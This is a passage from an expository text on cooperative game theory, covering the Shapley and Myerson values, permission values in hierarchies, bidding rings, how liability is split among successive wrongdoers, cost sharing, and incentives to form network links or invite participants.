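| Irrigation ditch | Upkeep of the section leading to the player | The player and everyone whose water passes the player |

### A bidding ring

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other in an auction. *Peer group situations and games* (Branzei, 2009) gives an example with three bidders who value an object at 100, 80 and 50. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the seller accepts no less than 25.

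Without a ring, bidder 1 wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If bidder 2 agrees to bid only 25, the price falls to bidder 3's 50, and the gain rises to 50. If bidder 3 joins as well, the price falls to 25 and the gain rises to 75. Bidders 2 and 3 gain nothing by colluding without bidder 1, who would still outbid them. Bidder 3 is also no use to bidder 1 alone, because bidder 2 would keep the price at 80. The bidders with higher valuations are therefore above those with lower ones, and the three contributions are 20, 30 and 25:

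| Part of the gain | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, available to bidder 1 alone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, from lowering the price from 80 to 50 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 25, from lowering the price from 50 to 25 | 8⅓ | 8⅓ | 8⅓ |
| Total | 43⅓ | 23⅓ | 8⅓ |

Bidder 1 buys the object for 25 and pays the other two bidders a total of 31⅔. She spends 56⅔ instead of 80, and the seller receives 55 less.

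Real bidding rings often divide the gain by holding a second auction among themselves, called a knockout. Graham, Marshall and Richard (1990), in *Differential Payments within a Bidder Coalition and the Shapley Value*, study rings whose members differ so much that smaller rings form inside larger ones, each with its own knockout. They find that in many settings the expected payments equal the Shapley value, so members can arrive at these shares without knowing the formula.

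Graham and colleagues also examine the incentive problems of nested knockouts. The formula gives members a reason to exaggerate how much they value the object. If the others believed that bidder 3 also valued it at 80, her share would rise from 8⅓ to 18⅓.

### Successive wrongdoers

Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, causing damage of 30,000 dollars. A hospital then treats the injury negligently and adds 20,000, and a careless rehabilitation clinic adds another 12,000. The hospital could not have made the injury worse if the driver had not caused it, and the clinic's mistake mattered only because of both earlier ones. Dehez and Ferey modelled such cases in 2013. Each earlier wrongdoer is above the later ones, and the amounts are now what the players owe:

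| | Driver | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Last 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 44,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

A division of the damages is in the core if each group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused without the others, and at most the damage that would not have happened without it. The driver must therefore pay between 30,000 and 62,000, and the clinic between 0 and 12,000. Divisions based on very different legal principles can meet these conditions. Holding each wrongdoer responsible only for the damage their own act added gives 30,000, 20,000 and 12,000, which is also in the core, as is making the driver pay for everything.

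A formula for dividing liability is useful only if someone who has paid more than their share can recover the excess from the others. Whether companies that jointly fixed prices can do this depends on the country. According to *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), a defendant in a US federal antitrust case has no right to compensation from the other defendants, a defendant in Japan can demand reimbursement, and the question is open in Australia.

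### Rivers, runways and ditches

On a polluted river, upstream towns rank above downstream towns in the hierarchy because their waste flows down to them. Suppose three towns each have a stretch of river that costs $6 million to clean. The town furthest upstream pays for all of its own stretch, half of the middle town's and a third of the last town's, a total of $11 million. The middle town pays $5 million and the last town pays $2 million.

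This only roughly follows the principle that polluters should pay. If the only factory on the river is in the middle town, the first town still pays 11 million. The rule makes sense when nobody knows where the pollution came from. If the towns can measure their emissions, using the measurements would be fairer.

The same numbers apply to three planes that share a runway. Suppose a runway long enough for the smallest plane costs 6 million dollars, one for the middle plane costs 12 million, and one for the largest costs 18 million. All three planes split the first 6 million equally, the two larger planes split the next 6 million, and the largest plane covers the last 6 million alone. The smallest plane therefore pays 2 million, the middle one 5 million and the largest 11 million.

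The runway problem becomes a peer group game if one asks what the airport would save without certain planes. It saves nothing if the smallest plane leaves while a larger one stays, so the larger planes are above it. If $c(S)$ is the cost of a runway for the planes in $S$, the saving is

$$c^*(S)=c(N)-c(N\setminus S).$$

The Shapley value is the same for costs and savings. A plane adds as much to the cost in one order of joining as it adds to the saving in the reverse order, and the average includes both orders.

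Suppose the first section of a branching irrigation ditch costs 12 to maintain and leads to farm A. From there, a branch to farm B costs 4 and a branch to farm C costs 6. All three farms need the first section, so each pays 4 for it. Farms B and C also pay for their own branches, so the totals are 4 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C.

Farms B and C are above farm A because the first section has to stay open as long as either of them uses it. Farm A then has two direct superiors, so this is no longer strictly a peer group game, but the conjunctive rule gives the same kind of split. Downstream farms help to pay for maintenance upstream, which is the reverse of the river case, where upstream towns help to pay for cleaning downstream.

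These payments are also stable, because no group of planes or farms pays more than it would if it built or maintained what it needs by itself.

### Should a veto earn anything?

In van den Brink's model of a firm, a manager who only grants permission can earn more than the people who do the work. This is hard to defend as fair pay, because being able to stop work, for example by locking the workshop door, does not by itself mean someone deserves half of what the workers make.

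The rule is usually said to measure bargaining power, not desert. In the bidding ring, for example, Bidder 3 has done nothing to deserve 8⅓ dollars, and the ring gains at the seller's expense. But she can raise the price from 25 to 50 by bidding honestly, so it is worth paying her not to.

As a prediction of bargaining, though, the model leaves out the firm's ability to replace managers and the worker's ability to take another job, which would often weaken a manager's position. If one worker produces 1 and needs a manager's permission, adding a second manager who could also give it cuts the first manager's share from ½ to ⅙. With a single manager, a worker who could earn 0.4 elsewhere would get 0.7 and the manager 0.3.

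Many managers also do useful work, such as planning and coordination. But if output stops without a manager, the restricted game and her wage are the same whether she organizes the work or only has the right to forbid it. We would need to know why output stops to judge whether she deserves that wage.

The formula is easier to defend as fair when it divides damages or costs. The driver pays part of the hospital's damage because he helped to cause it, and the large plane pays for most of the runway because it uses all of it. People are commonly expected to pay for damage they cause and facilities they use, but being able to obstruct others is not a common reason for deserving money. The equal split of liability is still open to dispute, because the formula considers only whether each act was necessary for the damage, not how careless it was. A driver who was briefly distracted and a surgeon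 who operated drunk would share the surgeon's damage equally.

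## Do these rules reward players for adding or cutting links?

So far, the graph has been fixed. In practice, people can often make a new contact, drop an old one or take on a second supervisor, and each sharing rule affects whether they want to. In the sale, for example, player 2 gets $8⅓ under the Myerson value if he carries offers between the seller and player 3, but only $1⅔ if those two can talk directly, so he would prefer that they have no link.

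### Who gains from a new link?

The seller and player 3 would each gain 3⅓ by meeting. Myerson's 1977 paper shows that in any superadditive game, neither player loses when a link is added between them. A link between $i$ and $j$ can change the worth only of coalitions that contain both. In such a coalition, the link may join two components into one, which earns at least as much as the two did separately. So $i$ adds at least as much as before to every coalition that contains $j$, and the same amount to every other coalition. The same is true of $j$ with the roles reversed.

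Superadditivity is needed here. If two players earn 1 each alone but a total of only 1 together, because they interfere with each other, linking them cuts each payoff from 1 to ½.

When two players form a link, other players can gain or lose. Player 2 loses when the seller and player 3 meet, but the seller gains 3⅓ if player 2, whom she already knows, meets player 3.

In a superadditive game, a pair that considers only the immediate effect of its own link has no reason to refuse it, and everyone can end up linked to everyone else. *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* (2002) reports that this complete graph is also stable in many games that are not superadditive. However, players who keep adjusting their links in response to one another can end up in a stable network that is worse for some players than another network and better for nobody.

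### Why players may stop after one link

A link that is beneficial at first can lead to further links that are not. Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson studied this problem in *Endogenous formation of links between players and of coalitions* (1988). In their game, pairs of players take turns deciding whether to link. Both players must agree, everyone sees each decision, and links are permanent. After each new link, every unlinked pair gets another chance, and the game ends when they all decline. The players then receive the Myerson value of the final graph.

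In a majority vote among three players, the payoffs are:

| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1-2 and 2-3 | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |
| All three | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

Suppose players 1 and 2 have linked. Player 2 could raise his payoff from ½ to ⅔ by linking with player 3, who would gladly accept. But players 1 and 3 would then have only ⅙ each, and could double this by linking with each other. Player 2 could not stop them and would end up with ⅓. If he foresees this, he turns player 3 down, and player 1 does the same. The game therefore ends with one link, although this reasoning does not determine which pair forms it.

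The result depends on links being permanent as well as on foresight. If players could cut links, players 1 and 2 could both cut their links to player 3 in the complete graph, which would raise their payoffs from ⅓ to ½. Neither would want to do this alone, because a player who cuts one link while the other two links remain gets only ⅙.

Leaving someone out doesn't reduce the group's total in the majority vote, but it does in the example that opens Aumann and Myerson's chapter. There, a single player earns 0, any pair earns 60 and all three earn 72. With one link, the two linked players get 30 each. A second link would give the middle player 44 and the others 14 each, and a third would give everyone 24. Two farsighted players therefore again stop after one link, and 12 of the possible 72 are lost. Most solutions in cooperative game theory assume that all three would cooperate.

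More generally, suppose a pair earns $b$ and all three players together earn 1. A single link then gives each linked player $b/2$, while the complete graph gives each player ⅓, so farsighted players leave someone out if $b$ is greater than ⅔. The unrestricted game also has no stable division above this threshold.

### When links cost something

In Myerson's model, three players on a line can earn as much together as three players who are all linked. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) lets worth depend on the network itself, so that links can have costs and short connections can be better than long ones. The Myerson value extends easily to this case if a coalition's worth is defined as the worth of the network that remains among its members. The Shapley value of this game is still the only rule that satisfies component efficiency and fairness.

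In one of their models, a player gets a benefit of $\delta^t$ from someone who is $t$ links away, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, and each link costs each of its ends $c$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.3. The Myerson value for three players is:

| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1-2-3 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| All three links | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 |

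The line is the best network, but players 1 and 3 both gain by adding a link between them, because it makes them less dependent on player 2. The link lowers the worth of the grand coalition by 0.1, which has a weight of ⅓ in the Shapley formula. It also raises what players 1 and 3 could earn without player 2 from 0 to 0.4, which has a weight of ⅙. Each of them therefore gains $0.4/6-0.1/3$, or about 0.03.

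An employer can have the same motive. Suppose the three players are workers who each bargain with the firm over their wage, and the firm cannot immediately replace anyone who leaves. Adding the third link again reduces output from 1.3 to 1.2, but the firm's profit rises from 0.392 to 0.4. The central worker's wage falls from 0.392 to 0.267 because the other two can now communicate without her.

Jackson and Wolinsky call a network pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked players can add a link that benefits one of them without hurting the other. By this test, the line in the example is unstable and the complete graph is stable.

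Players can also form too few links to a central player. Suppose five players keep their own benefits and pay their own costs, $\delta$ is still 0.5, and a link now costs each end 0.55. The network with the highest total payoff, 2.6, is a star, in which one player has links to all the others. The four outer players get 0.7 each, but the central player gets −0.2 and would rather cut her links. A ring of five players is pairwise stable, but each player gets only 0.4, for a total of 2.0.

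### No rule avoids the conflict completely

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that with three or more players, no sharing rule can always make at least one of the best networks stable if it ignores players' names and satisfies component efficiency.

Their proof uses an example very close to the majority vote. A network of three players is worth 1 if it has one link, 1.1 if it has two and 1 if it has three. Since the rule ignores players' names, the two linked players must get ½ each in the one-link network, and all three players must get ⅓ each in the three-link network. With two links, the middle player must get at least ½, or she would cut one of them. That leaves at most 0.6 for the other two players, or 0.3 each. They can get ⅓ each by linking to each other, so the two-link network is unstable even though it is worth the most.

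Favouring players based on who they are does not solve the problem if two players who form a link can also compensate each other. Giving up component efficiency solves it, because if all players share the total equally, including those without links, everyone wants the network with the highest worth. But this means paying people who have nothing to do with the project, and those who do the work might prefer to keep the proceeds.

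### Networks that could have formed

The Myerson value of a network depends only on the worth of that network and its parts. Jackson (2005), in *Allocation rules for network games*, objects that players who can still change the network should also consider other possible networks.

Suppose the links 1-2 and 2-3, alone or together, are worth 1, and every network that includes the link 1-3 is worth 0. On the line 1-2-3, the Myerson value gives players 1, 2 and 3 shares of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Suppose instead that every network with at least one link is worth 1. The Myerson value of the line is the same, although players 1 and 3 could now produce 1 without player 2 by linking to each other, and any of the three could have been in the middle.

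Jackson also criticizes Myerson's fairness axiom. In the first case, if only players 1 and 2 are linked, the axiom gives them ½ each, even though player 2 could link with player 3 instead and player 1 has no other useful partner.

One of his alternatives, the player-based flexible network rule, has three steps:

1. Find the most that each coalition could earn with any network among its own members.
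2. Take the Shapley value of the resulting game.
3. Scale all payoffs by the same factor so that they add up to the worth of the actual network.

In the first case, this still gives ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. In the second, it gives everyone ⅓.

The rule also removes the reason to add wasteful links. In the example with link costs of 0.3, it gives each player 0.43 on the line and 0.40 in the complete graph. Each player always gets a fixed fraction of the network's worth, so nobody can gain by adding or cutting links in the network with the highest worth.

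This does not contradict Jackson and Wolinsky's theorem, because the rule violates component efficiency. If any link is worth 1 and only players 1 and 2 are linked, player 3 still gets ⅓. Players 1 and 2 could refuse to give player 3 this share and keep everything. Jackson acknowledges that the rule's payoffs can lie outside the core, and proposes a version of the nucleolus that lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. Navarro (2008), in *A Sensitive Flexible Network Approach*, also treats the network as flexible but does not allow transfers between components.

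Jackson's objection is convincing if the players negotiate before they settle on a network, but less so if changing the network is very expensive. A company that owns the only pipeline between two others can charge for its position, even if someone else could have built the pipeline twenty years ago.

### Who wants another superior?

A new arrow affects more than the two players it joins. Suppose player $j$ already has a direct superior $g$, and player $h$ becomes another. In a monotone game on a hierarchy with one top player and no directed cycles, the permission values change as follows:

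| Player | If all superiors must agree | If one superior is enough |
|---|---|---|
| New superior $h$ | Never loses | Never loses |
| Existing superior $g$ | Never gains | Never gains |
| Subordinate $j$ | Never gains | Never loses |

The new superior $h$ never loses under either rule, because $h$ adds at least as much to each coalition as before. Under the conjunctive rule, coalitions in which $h$ can act earn the same as before, but removing $h$ from them may now disable $j$. Under the disjunctive rule, coalitions in which $h$ can act may earn more, while those without $h$ earn the same. If $h$ lacks permission to act, $h$ adds nothing with or without the new arrow.

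The existing superior $g$ never gains, because $g$'s permission may no longer be enough under the conjunctive rule and may no longer be necessary under the disjunctive rule.

Under the disjunctive rule, adding a second superior is therefore like adding a communication link, provided the new superior and the subordinate both have to agree. Neither of them loses, and $g$ is in the same position as the go-between in the sale. Under the conjunctive rule, the subordinate has no reason to agree, so someone else would usually have to impose the second superior.

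These results can fail if the game is not monotone. Suppose player 1 commands players 2, 3 and 5, and player 3 commands player 4. Player 4 causes a loss of 0.7 when working without player 5, but the two earn 0.3 together. Under the disjunctive rule, player 2 gets 0. If player 2 also gains authority over player 4, player 2's payoff falls to −1/120, because player 2's arrival can now allow player 4 to work, and cause the loss, before player 5 arrives. Player 5's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3.

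### When a veto backfires

A superior can also change the game without changing the graph, by insisting on taking part in everything a subordinate does. If $i$ vetoes a direct subordinate $j$ in this way, $j$ contributes nothing to coalitions without $i$:

$$v'(S)=\begin{cases}v(S) & \text{if } i\in S,\\ v(S\setminus\{j\}) & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

Veto monotonicity requires that giving player $i$ a veto over player $j$ never reduces $i$'s payoff. The conjunctive permission value satisfies this condition because $j$ already needed $i$'s permission, so the veto doesn't change the restricted game.

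The local permission value violates the condition. On the chain from 1 to 2 to 3, player 2's share falls from ½ to ⅓ if the project needs player 2's work as well as player 3's. Giving player 2 a veto has the same effect. Either change gives player 1 a claim on the project without giving player 2 any new power over player 3.

Player 2 loses more with more direct superiors. If there are $m$ superiors, the veto makes $m+2$ players necessary, so player 2's payoff falls from ½ to $1/(m+2)$. For a manager who answers to a board of five, all of whom must agree, the payoff would fall from ½ to 1/7.

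### Inviting others to join

Some projects recruit people through existing participants. In *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) study how to pay participants so that they invite everyone they can. Zhang and Zhao represent each invitation as an arrow from the sender to the recipient.

In their example, players 1 and 2 start the project. Player 1 can invite player 3, and player 2 can invite player 4. Players 1 and 3 have the same skill, which is worth 1 if at least one of them is there. Player 4 adds another 1, and player 2 adds nothing except the invitation. If everyone joins, the payoffs are:

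| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Permission value | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Under the Shapley value, player 1 gets 1 by not inviting player 3, so player 1 loses half of the payoff by inviting a competitor. Player 2 gains nothing by inviting player 4. Under the permission value, player 2 gains ½ by inviting player 4, and player 1 gets 1 either way.

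Zhang and Zhao prove that under the permission value, inviting everyone you can is at least as good as inviting fewer people, whatever the others do. This holds in every monotone game in which each newcomer has only one possible inviter. To see why, take any order of joining and insert the people whom player $i$ could invite. They can do nothing until $i$ joins. Those who joined before $i$ become active when $i$ joins, which can only increase what $i$ adds, and those who join later do not change it.

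The same result holds if players' weights in the division depend on their distance from the start. This covers a well-known scheme from 2009, when the US defence research agency DARPA challenged teams to locate a set of red balloons. The winning team, from MIT, promised half of the reward for each balloon to its finder, a quarter to whoever had invited the finder, and so on, and kept the rest. If a team member invites someone who then invites the finder, the three get ¼, ¼ and ½. The unweighted permission value would give them ⅓ each.

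Zhang and Zhao also show that, for such searches, a rule is a weighted permission value if it depends only on people's positions in the chain, pays something to everyone on it and distributes the whole reward. This is less informative than it sounds, because the weights can be almost anything. The proof uses the payoffs as the weights.

If people can have several possible inviters, the guarantee also requires that the weights depend only on a player's distance from the start and do not fall as that distance grows. It is still unknown exactly which rules encourage people to invite everyone.

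The incentive can also be very weak. Player 1 gets the same amount with or without player 3, so if sending the invitation takes even a little effort, player 1 has a reason not to send it.

A more serious problem in practice is that people can invite accounts they control. If a team member directly invites someone who finds a balloon, the permission value and the MIT scheme both pay the finder ½. But if the finder first invites a fake account and reports the balloon from there, the two accounts together get ⅔ under the permission value and ¾ under the MIT scheme. The theorem does not cover this because its players can choose only which real people to invite.
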